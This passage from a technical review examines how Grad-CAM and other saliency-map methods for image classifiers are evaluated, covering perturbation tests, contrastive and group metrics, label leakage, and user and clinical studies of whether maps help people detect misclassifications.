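A map can also do well at the pointing game without depending much on the target class. On the scans, LayerCAM scored highest of the eight existing methods, at 30.73%. When the researchers replaced the final classifier's weights with random ones, LayerCAM's maps still correlated at 0.920 with the originals, compared with 0.330 for Grad-CAM. If an image contains one prominent object, a method can highlight it without identifying the evidence for any particular class. Images with several annotated classes are a better test, if each class gets its own map.

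A faithful map may also score poorly on localisation. Gliomas and meningiomas, two kinds of brain tumour, cover a similar number of cells in the network's last layer, but Grad-CAM's lift was 1.30 for gliomas and 3.01 for meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise gliomas partly by changes in the tissue around the annotated tumour. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, a map that highlighted that tissue would be accurate but get a lower localisation score.

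### Masking pixels under both labels

Perturbation tests avoid this problem because they check a map against the network instead of an annotation. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) ran these tests on a vision transformer with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, once with the predicted class as the target and once with the true label. In the positive test, they masked pixels from most to least relevant, so accuracy should fall quickly if the map is good. In the negative test, they masked the least relevant pixels first, so accuracy should stay high. The score for each test is the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% of pixels masked.

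| Method | Negative, predicted class | Negative, true label | Positive, predicted class | Positive, true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 42.02 | 34.06 | 33.56 |
| LRP | 43.49 | 43.49 | 41.94 | 41.93 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 50.49 | 19.64 | 19.64 |
| The method of Chefer and colleagues | 54.16 | 55.04 | 17.03 | 16.04 |

Higher values are better in the negative test, and lower values are better in the positive test. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a class's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Partial LRP applies this to only part of the network.

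The two labels give the same map on a correctly classified image, so every difference in the table comes from misclassified images. If the network gets a fifth of the images wrong, Grad-CAM's average improvement of 0.50 points corresponds to 2.5 points on those images. Partial LRP's results are the same to two decimal places in both tests. This is much more likely to be because its maps hardly depend on the target class than because they change in ways that cancel out. Chefer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from pictures with two objects, where the LRP maps look alike for both classes.

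A difference between the columns is therefore evidence of class sensitivity, but the size of the difference isn't a good measure of that sensitivity because it depends on how many images the network misclassifies and on whether the changes in the map affect accuracy. A method can also score well without being class-sensitive. Raw attention gives the same map for every class, yet it beats Grad-CAM by a wide margin in both tests, as does partial LRP. The Grad-CAM results come from an adaptation to transformers that uses the last attention layer, so they don't show how Grad-CAM would do on a convolutional network.

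### Why an accuracy score favours the true-class map

Both of Grad-CAM's scores improve when the target is the true label, as Chefer and colleagues expected for class-specific methods. But the improvement doesn't mean the true-class maps are more faithful, because accuracy measures how often the network chooses the true label.

In the mug example, the network classifies the bowl as a mug, with maps of (4, 4, 8, 0) for "mug" and (7, 4, 0, 3) for "bowl". Suppose that masking a position removes everything it adds to the logits, and that a researcher masks one, then two, then three positions in the order given by each map. The researcher can score the results by accuracy, which counts the steps at which the top class is "bowl", the true label, or by agreement, which counts the steps at which it is still "mug", the original prediction.

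| Test | Map that sets the order | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (low is good) | Mug | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Positive (low is good) | Bowl | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Negative (high is good) | Mug | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Negative (high is good) | Bowl | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The mug map gets the worst possible result in both tests when they are scored by accuracy, and the best when they are scored by agreement. The bowl map's results are the reverse. Yet both maps are exact breakdowns of their logits. In the positive test, the mug map ranks the false handle first, and masking the handle corrects the error. A good explanation of the error should achieve this, but it counts as a failure when the test is scored by accuracy.

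The test should therefore score the same class that the map explains. If the map explains the predicted class, the test should measure agreement with the original prediction or the probability of the predicted class. If it explains the true class, the test should measure accuracy or the probability of the true label.

A more recent study, *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), seems to match them. It reports both tests on three sizes of a vision transformer called DeiT, and says the score is measured against the predicted or the target class. "Target" means the true label, as in the tables of Chefer and colleagues. Every score is lower with the true label than with the predicted class. For the largest model and an existing method called AttnLRP, the negative score falls from 52.185 to 47.516, which is worse, and the positive score falls from 10.784 to 8.032, which is better.

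This is most likely because the scoring changes along with the map. Agreement with the original prediction starts at 100% before any masking, while accuracy starts at the network's score on intact images, so its whole curve is lower. If so, the difference between the two columns is weak evidence about class sensitivity, unlike the difference in the earlier study.

The choice of label can change which method wins. On the largest model, Bakish and colleagues' method beats AttnLRP in the positive test with the predicted class (9.918 against 10.784) but loses to it with the true label (9.237 against 8.032). Both results are correct because they concern different questions, but reporting only one would make one method look like the clear winner.

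### Three protocols and what each leaves out

Most tests follow one of three protocols, which differ only in how they treat the network's errors.

| Protocol | What it can show | What it leaves out | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, predicted class | Whether maps explain the network's decisions, right or wrong | Evidence for the true label on errors | Cai |
| All images, true label | Whether maps find the evidence for the recorded class | The reason for a wrong prediction | Bakish and colleagues, as one of two settings |
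| Correct images only | How methods compare when the two labels agree | All errors | Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, on photographs |

Cai chose the predicted class partly to keep the classifier's accuracy from affecting the comparison. That works for the choice of target, but the results can still vary with the network. One of Cai's measures is average drop, which is how much the target's probability falls when the network is given only the parts of the image that the map highlights, so lower is better. Cai also drew maps with random channel weights as a baseline.

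| Network | Accuracy | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Average drop, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 18.73 | 71.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 13.84 | 67.35 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.38% | 12.83 | 65.07 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.32% | 12.44 | 64.14 |

Both kinds of map do better on the more accurate networks. Random weights explain nothing, so at least part of the improvement must come from the networks themselves, perhaps because masking changes their predictions less. Accuracy isn't the only factor, since EfficientNet-B0 is nearly as accurate as ResNet-152 but has an average drop of 69.13 with random weights. Comparing results across networks is therefore risky even with the predicted class. Within ResNet-18, the average drops of Grad-CAM and Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, differ by only 0.02 points, far less than the gaps between networks.

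The true-label protocol has a different weakness in tests based on probability. When the network misclassifies an image, the true label may start with a probability of 0.001. If masking raises it to 0.002, the probability has doubled but is still close to zero. Measures that use relative changes, or that count how often the probability rises, can therefore give a lot of weight to changes that don't matter. Measuring the change in the logit gap between the true label and the predicted class avoids this.

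Testing only correctly classified images, as in the CASE diagnostic and the main CheXlocalize results, ensures that the predicted class and the true label match, but it leaves explanations of misclassified images untested. If the test compares several networks, it should use only images that all of them classify correctly, as Selvaraju and colleagues did in their trust study. Otherwise a weaker network may be tested on an easier set of images.

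Instead of one average, a study can report separate results for correctly classified images, errors with the predicted class as the target, and errors with the true label as the target. Each of the two error results needs a score that matches its target. This takes one extra backward pass per error, and it avoids an average in which the weight of the errors depends on the network's accuracy.

### Tests for contrastive maps

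None of these protocols directly tests a map of why one class scored higher than another. Elisha and colleagues propose four measures for contrastive and group explanations. For each measure, they black out the most highlighted 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

Their measure for two classes starts from a map of what favours class B over class A. If the map is right, masking its bright regions should help A:

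$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\rho\big[\,p_A(x_\rho) - p_B(x_\rho)\,\big]$$

Here $x_\rho$ is the image with a fraction $\rho$ of its pixels masked, AUC is the area under the curve, and CCS is the Contrastive Contrastivity Score. In the experiments, A is the predicted class and B is the closest competing class in the same group.

In the mug example, A is "mug" and B is "bowl". The map of what favours "bowl" over "mug" is (3, 0, −8, 3). Masking its two bright positions, a and d, raises the probability lead of "mug" over "bowl" from 0.24 to 0.74, so the map passes. But the lead was already positive before masking, and a network that is very sure of its predictions will tend to start with a higher score, whatever the map shows. This affects comparisons between networks, but not comparisons between methods on the same images and network.

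The same formula can test an explanation of an error if A is the true label and B is the wrongly predicted class. The map is then (−3, 0, 8, −3), and masking c changes the lead of "bowl" from −0.24 to 0.60. Elisha and colleagues didn't test errors this way.

Their other three measures cover questions about groups:

- Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) is for "Why sports car and not other cars?" It combines the fall in the probability of "sports car" with the average rise of the other cars.
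- The Pointwise Group Score (PGS) is for "Why car?" and measures the average fall across all the classes in the group.
- The Contrastive Group Score (CGS) is for "Why car and not truck?" It combines the average fall in one group with the average rise in the other.

For Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, CCS was 22.64, CGC was 4.52 and PGS was 42.58. Elisha and colleagues conclude from such differences that groups are easier to explain than single classes. That may be true, but the measures use different formulas, so a higher number on one doesn't mean its task is easier. The scale of PGS is also unclear. Class probabilities sum to one, so their average fall over a group of five classes can't exceed 0.2, or 20%. A score of 42.58 would require very small groups or a different scale from the one in the published formula.

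They also criticise older contrastive measures. CDS follows only class A after masking and ignores B. CAUC multiplies the two classes' scores, so a map can get a misleading result when B's score was low from the start. These are good reasons to prefer a difference of probabilities. Their argument against another measure, CDROP, is weaker because it judges the measure by whether it favours the method they expected to win. IIA, a method that combines information from several layers, came first on CCS but third on CDROP, and they take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed because IIA's maps look focused and contrastive.

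### Errors with a known cause

Any test that blacks out pixels also gives the network a kind of image it was not trained on. The shape of the masked area can reveal the class by itself, a form of label leakage covered in the next section. Yang and colleagues avoid much of this by creating errors with a known cause.

One way to test explanation methods is to train a network on images, some of which carry a trigger, such as a faint watermark, and a label chosen for the attack. The network then predicts the attack class for up to 100% of images with the trigger. The predicted class and the true label differ by design, and a good map for the predicted class should highlight the trigger.

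The test replaces the highlighted pixels with the same pixels from the clean image and runs the network again. One score counts how often the network still predicts the attack class, and another measures how much of the trigger the map found. A third follows the logits of both classes. Let $R_T$ be the share of the true label's lost logit that the repair restores, and let $R_P$ be the share of the attack class's extra logit that remains. For each image, the score is

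$$R_T^2 + (1-R_P)^2$$

A perfect repair gives $R_T = 1$ and $R_P = 0$, for a score of 2. Yang and colleagues include both classes because a method might find pixels that weaken the wrong class without restoring the right one, which a test that measured only the predicted class would miss.

This is close to what a developer wants from an explanation of an error, namely a region whose repair changes the wrong answer back to the right one. But here the network has learned to rely on an artificial pattern, and every image has a clean copy. An ordinary photograph of a bowl that looks like a mug has no clean copy, and the network's error may depend on several weak cues instead of one trigger. A method that reliably finds triggers may still do poorly on such errors.

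## How a map for one class can mislead its reader

A Grad-CAM map highlights the evidence for one class and leaves the evidence against it dark. A reader who judges the image by the map's bright regions may therefore think that class more likely than the whole image warrants. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) argues that most popular explanation methods have this problem, whether the target is the true label or the predicted class.

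The mug example shows how a map for one class can mislead. The table gives the class probabilities for the whole photograph and then, for each map, the probabilities if only its brightest position contributed to the logits.

| What contributes | Mug | Bowl | Spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| Only c, the brightest position in the mug map | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Only a, the brightest position in the bowl map | 27% | 57% | 16% |

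Each map makes its own class look like the winner, although the photograph and the network are the same.

Jethani and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hospital's discharge summary. A model puts the patient's chance of readmission at 55%, and the summary contains the phrase "pt denies chest pain". The word "denies" counts against readmission, so a method that highlights evidence for readmission leaves it out. The reader sees "chest pain", and the apparent chance of readmission rises to 80%. In terms of odds, hiding this one word moves them from about 1.2 to 1 up to 4 to 1. (The percentages are invented for illustration.)

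### Three lemmas about what a map gives away

Let $e(x,c)$ be the scores a method gives to the parts of an input $x$ for target class $c$. Let $x_{\text{top}_n(e)}$ be the highest-scoring $n$% of parts, and let $F$ give the true probability of a label when only certain parts are visible. A method is class-dependent if its scores change with $c$, as Grad-CAM's do.

The first lemma concerns maps for the true label $y$. For some class-dependent methods, some data and some $n$,

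$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x,y))})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big]$$

On average, the selected parts then predict the true label better than the whole input does. This is label leakage, because the extra accuracy can't come from the input and must come from the label that the method received.

The proof uses an input with two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is random between 0 and 1, and the second is always 0.5. The probability that the label is 1 is the average of the two. The method shows $x_1$ when it supports the true label and otherwise shows the uninformative 0.5. If $x_1$ is 0.2 and the label is 1, the label has a probability of 35% given the full input, but 50% once the method hides the 0.2. If $x_1$ is 0.8 and the label is 1, the method shows it, and the probability stays at 65%. The selection never lowers the probability given to the true label and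 often raises it. Over all inputs, the average log-probability of the true label rises from −0.65 to −0.55.

According to the second lemma, this can't happen if the scores depend on the input alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x))})\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big]$$

A predicted-class map doesn't leak the true label on average, because the network computes the predicted class from the input. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, shows that processing an input can't add information about its label.

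But the third lemma shows that a predicted-class map can still exaggerate. Writing $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, there are methods for which some inputs satisfy

$$F(\hat{y} \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x,\hat{y}))}) > F(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

The proof uses two yes-or-no features and three classes. The model gives class 1 a probability of 100% if the first feature is present and the second is absent, and 50% otherwise. The other two classes share the rest, so the model always predicts class 1. The method shows the first feature if it is present and the second if it is not.

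| First feature | Second feature | Share of inputs | Class 1, full input | Feature shown | Class 1, shown feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 40% | 50% | First | 75% |
| Present | Absent | 40% | 100% | First | 75% |
| Absent | Present | 10% | 50% | Second | 50% |
| Absent | Absent | 10% | 50% | Second | 90% |

In the first row, the method hides the feature that should have made the reader doubt the prediction. The predicted class also looks too likely on average, at 74% instead of 70%. This doesn't contradict the second lemma, which concerns the true label. When the true label is class 2 or 3, the selection often makes that class look less likely than it should, which outweighs the gains.

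All three proofs use hand-built examples, so they show what can happen, not how often it happens with Grad-CAM. The harm also depends on the reader. A developer who already knows that the photograph shows a bowl doesn't learn the label from a bowl map, but a doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis could treat a map drawn for the true label as independent support for it.

### Explanations that preserve the whole distribution

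Jethani and colleagues propose distribution-aware methods, which select the parts that best preserve the probabilities of all classes together. The ideal method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,n}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(\mathbf{y}\mid x)\,\|\,F(\mathbf{y}\mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x))})\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If a word such as "denies" has a large effect on the probabilities, this method should show it.

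In the mug example, keeping only positions a and c gives "mug" 76% and "bowl" 22%, which is closer to the original 62% and 37% than keeping any other two positions. Keeping only a and b, the two brightest positions in the bowl map, gives "bowl" 61%.

The methods that Jethani and colleagues test include two of their own, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL. Both estimate Shapley values, which credit each part of the input with its average contribution when added to every possible subset of the other parts. Here, a part's contribution is how much closer it brings the distribution to the original. FastSHAP-KL trains a second network to produce these values in one pass. An older method, REAL-X, learns to select a small set of parts that preserves the distribution.

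A distribution-aware map doesn't show which class each region supports, which is a drawback for anyone studying an error. Positions a and c would both be bright, although a supports "bowl" and c supports "mug". A contrastive map shows that difference.

Jethani and colleagues also concede that a map for one class suits some questions, as long as the class is the same for every input. Their example is a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist who wants to strengthen that effect needs to know which parts of a molecule support it. In imaging, the equivalent would be a map for "pneumonia" on every X-ray. The choice of target then gives no information about the individual patient, but the map still leaves out any evidence against pneumonia.

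### Measuring leakage on ECGs, retinas and discharge summaries

To see whether real methods leak, Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent and three distribution-aware methods on three tasks. The first was to detect right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, in electrocardiograms (ECGs). The second was to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale from retinal photographs. The third was to predict readmission within 30 days from discharge summaries. They tested Grad-CAM only on the first two tasks because it requires a convolutional network.

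For each method, they revealed the highest-scoring 1% of the input, then 5%, and so on up to 100%, and recorded the average log-probability of the true label at each step. These values form the inclusion curve. The area under it, called iAUC, is the curve's average height, and higher is better. The probabilities came from a separate surrogate model trained to classify inputs with random parts missing, so the masked images resembled its training data.

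Random masks also prevent the surrogate from learning to link a mask's shape to a class. Suppose a method highlighted the top left corner of every bowl and the top right corner of every mug. A model trained on those selections could predict the class from which corner was visible and ignore the pixels. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced an evaluator with random masks, EVAL-X, for this reason. But Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) prove in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that EVAL-X and two other scores don't reliably rank explanations without such hidden codes above those that have them. They propose a replacement, STRIPE-X, that does.

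When the target was the true label, many of the class-dependent methods scored above the full-input level on all three tasks. A small part of the input seemed to predict the label better than the whole input did, which is possible under the first lemma.

However, leakage isn't the only possible cause. The surrogate only estimates the probabilities, and its estimates may be better when few parts are visible. By the second lemma, the distribution-aware methods can't truly do better than the full input, so Jethani and colleagues use them to judge the size of this error. FastSHAP-KL on the retinal images and SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries did slightly exceed the full input, but by less than the class-dependent methods did. Jethani and colleagues conclude that most of the class-dependent methods' excess is leakage.

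That seems likely, but it assumes that the surrogate's errors are similar for the parts that both kinds of method select. A closer control would be the same method's inclusion curve with the predicted class as the target, because the second lemma applies there too. Only misclassified inputs could make the two curves differ.

Jethani and colleagues do report the iAUC of every method with the predicted class as the target. These are some of the results:

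| Method | Type | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Class-dependent | −0.069 | −1.988 | Not tested |
| LIME | Class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| REAL-X | Distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | Not tested |
| SHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |

Grad-CAM scored almost as well as the best method, REAL-X, on the ECGs, but it had the lowest score of all ten methods on the retinal images. REAL-X did poorly there too, and on the discharge summaries the class-dependent methods were slightly better on average. Considering all classes evidently doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Jethani and colleagues point out that none of their distribution-aware methods optimises iAUC directly.

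For the retinal images, the ranking of the methods is more informative than the scores themselves. The test set had equal numbers of all five grades, so assigning each grade a 20% probability would score −1.61, better than Grad-CAM. The surrogate probably did worse than that because 73.5% of the images in the full dataset were healthy, which would bias it toward predicting a healthy eye when little of the image was visible.

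### What people believe when the prediction is wrong

Leakage would matter less if people could tell from a map that a prediction was wrong. The AlexNet and VGG-16 trust study couldn't test this because it used only correct predictions. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) also included wrong ones. It covered four explanation methods in 19 studies, each with 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

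In one task, participants saw a photograph with the map for the predicted class and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw maps for four classes and picked the one they thought was correct, as well as the one they thought the network had predicted. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the maps. With Grad-CAM, the results were:

| Participants' answer | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
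|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction (one map) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Found the true class (four maps) | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Found the predicted class (four maps) | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When shown one map, participants believed most of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but they had no comparison group without maps, because those participants would have had nothing to judge by. The study shows that the maps failed to expose most errors, but not whether the maps made people more trusting.

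People also liked having explanations. Across all the studies, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate than one with them, and they required the largest margin for high-risk uses.

*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) included a group without maps. The 150 crowd workers saw an ImageNet photograph and its correct label, were told that an algorithm had misclassified it, and guessed the wrong label from five options. Some also saw five maps explaining the network's prediction: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from Extremal Perturbation.

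The maps made the guesses worse. Accuracy was 81% without maps and 73% with them in the first experiment. In the second, which used the same 200 photographs for both groups and separate workers, it was 73% without and 63% with. The loss was largest for two kinds of error:

| Kind of error (second experiment) | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The two classes look alike | 84% | 66% |
| The network relied on the surroundings | 59% | 41% |
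| The network chose another object in the picture | 71% | 74% |
| The network relied on part of the object | 52% | 57% |

The two small gains aren't statistically significant. The other four options were random ImageNet classes, so workers without maps could often pick the class that looked most like the object. The maps may have distracted the other workers from this strategy. Because those workers saw all five maps at once, the result can't be attributed to Grad-CAM alone. The workers also knew that the network was wrong, so the experiment tested whether they understood an error, not whether they could detect one.

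### Clinical studies

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested error detection with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant looked for abnormalities in three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand. They gave an answer, saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, answered again, and then saw the network's diagnosis and its confidence. The network was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study, so its output could often have misled participants.

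| Participants' accuracy | No AI output | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right, all participants | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Network wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Network wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the network was right, the heatmap didn't improve readers' accuracy on average, but the diagnosis did. When the network was wrong, accuracy fell after both the heatmap and the diagnosis, although Rainey and colleagues report no statistically significant effect for these cases. On examinations with an abnormality, the heatmap significantly lowered accuracy, and the diagnosis then raised it again. Trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups, which was sensible because the network was so unreliable.

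Participants had to interpret the heatmap before they knew the diagnosis. According to the paper, the map shows what contributed most to the abnormality score. If so, a bright patch was evidence for "abnormal" even when the network's answer was "normal", and participants had no way of knowing when this was the case.

A more attentive reader might not do much better. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a calculation instead of a reader. They drew the Grad-CAM map for each finding that a network reported on chest X-rays from three sites, and measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. They then checked how well this measure separated correct findings from false alarms, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. For a DenseNet-121 network, the AUROC was 0.484 at the hospital that supplied the training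 data and 0.618 at a site in Vietnam. The network's confidence did better at both, at 0.646 and 0.685. Adding the map measure to a detector based on confidence never raised the AUROC by more than 0.011.

Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm needs strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real finding. Their measure is crude because it checks only whether the bright patch lies in the chest, while a radiologist would check whether it covers a plausible lesion. But it does show that a bright patch in the right area is not enough to reassure a reader that the prediction is correct.

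Wrong advice can lower readers' accuracy even without a map. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of the least experienced from 79.7% to 19.8%. Studies of explained advice therefore need to measure the effect of the same advice without an explanation. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), a survey of 33 physicians, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, but this figure pools explanations that used text, images or both. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians whose accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a biased model gave them explained advice. The explanations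 didn't help them notice the bias, but the fall may be due to the advice itself.

Other studies are more favourable to saliency maps. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone. With the maps, they were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. This experiment is the strongest evidence against the general claim that maps mislead people. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM raised three radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9%, but they always saw the heatmaps on their second reading of the same scans, so familiarity with the scans may explain some of the gain.

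Self-reported trust is a poor substitute for these measurements. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust in 86.7% of evaluations after seeing Grad-CAM maps. The seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) found the maps too broad, and five said they fully distrusted the model. Neither result shows whether people would reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites evidence that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and still follow it.

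### Would maps for several classes help?

Jethani and colleagues say that anyone using a class-dependent method should look at the maps for every class, since evidence hidden in one map may appear in another. They admit that this may be an unrealistic burden. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, and even the five grades of eye disease would require five heatmaps per patient.

Showing only the leading classes reduces the work, but the four-map task in *HIVE* suggests that the extra maps may not help much. When the network was wrong, participants found the true class about as often as by guessing (25%). On the bird photographs, they could identify the class the network had predicted more than half the time. The maps therefore helped them somewhat to tell what the network had predicted, but hardly helped them judge whether it was right.

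One reason may be that the maps look too similar, as Williamson and colleagues found for the two highest-ranked classes on some networks. A common colour scale may not be enough either. Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, which by design predicts the class with the most strongly activated heatmap, so participants only had to pick the reddest of four maps. On misclassified birds, they succeeded in 30.0% of cases. The task would have been trivial if the scores had been printed.

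Scores also supply information that surgeons found lacking in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*. One participant remarked that a saliency map shows where the AI is looking but "not whether it's confident about its predictions". But confidence can mislead too. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists said that a plausible heatmap together with a certainty of 70–80% led them to revise their initial decision. This combination helps only if the network is usually right at that level of certainty.

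A reasonable compromise for most readers is to show two maps, each labeled with its class name and probability. One is for the predicted class, and the other is for the next most probable class or the diagnosis the reader suspects. This doubles the number of heatmaps, and none of these studies tested whether it helps people catch errors. The *HIVE* participants had neither class names nor expert knowledge, so a radiologist who can check each map against a specific disease might do better.
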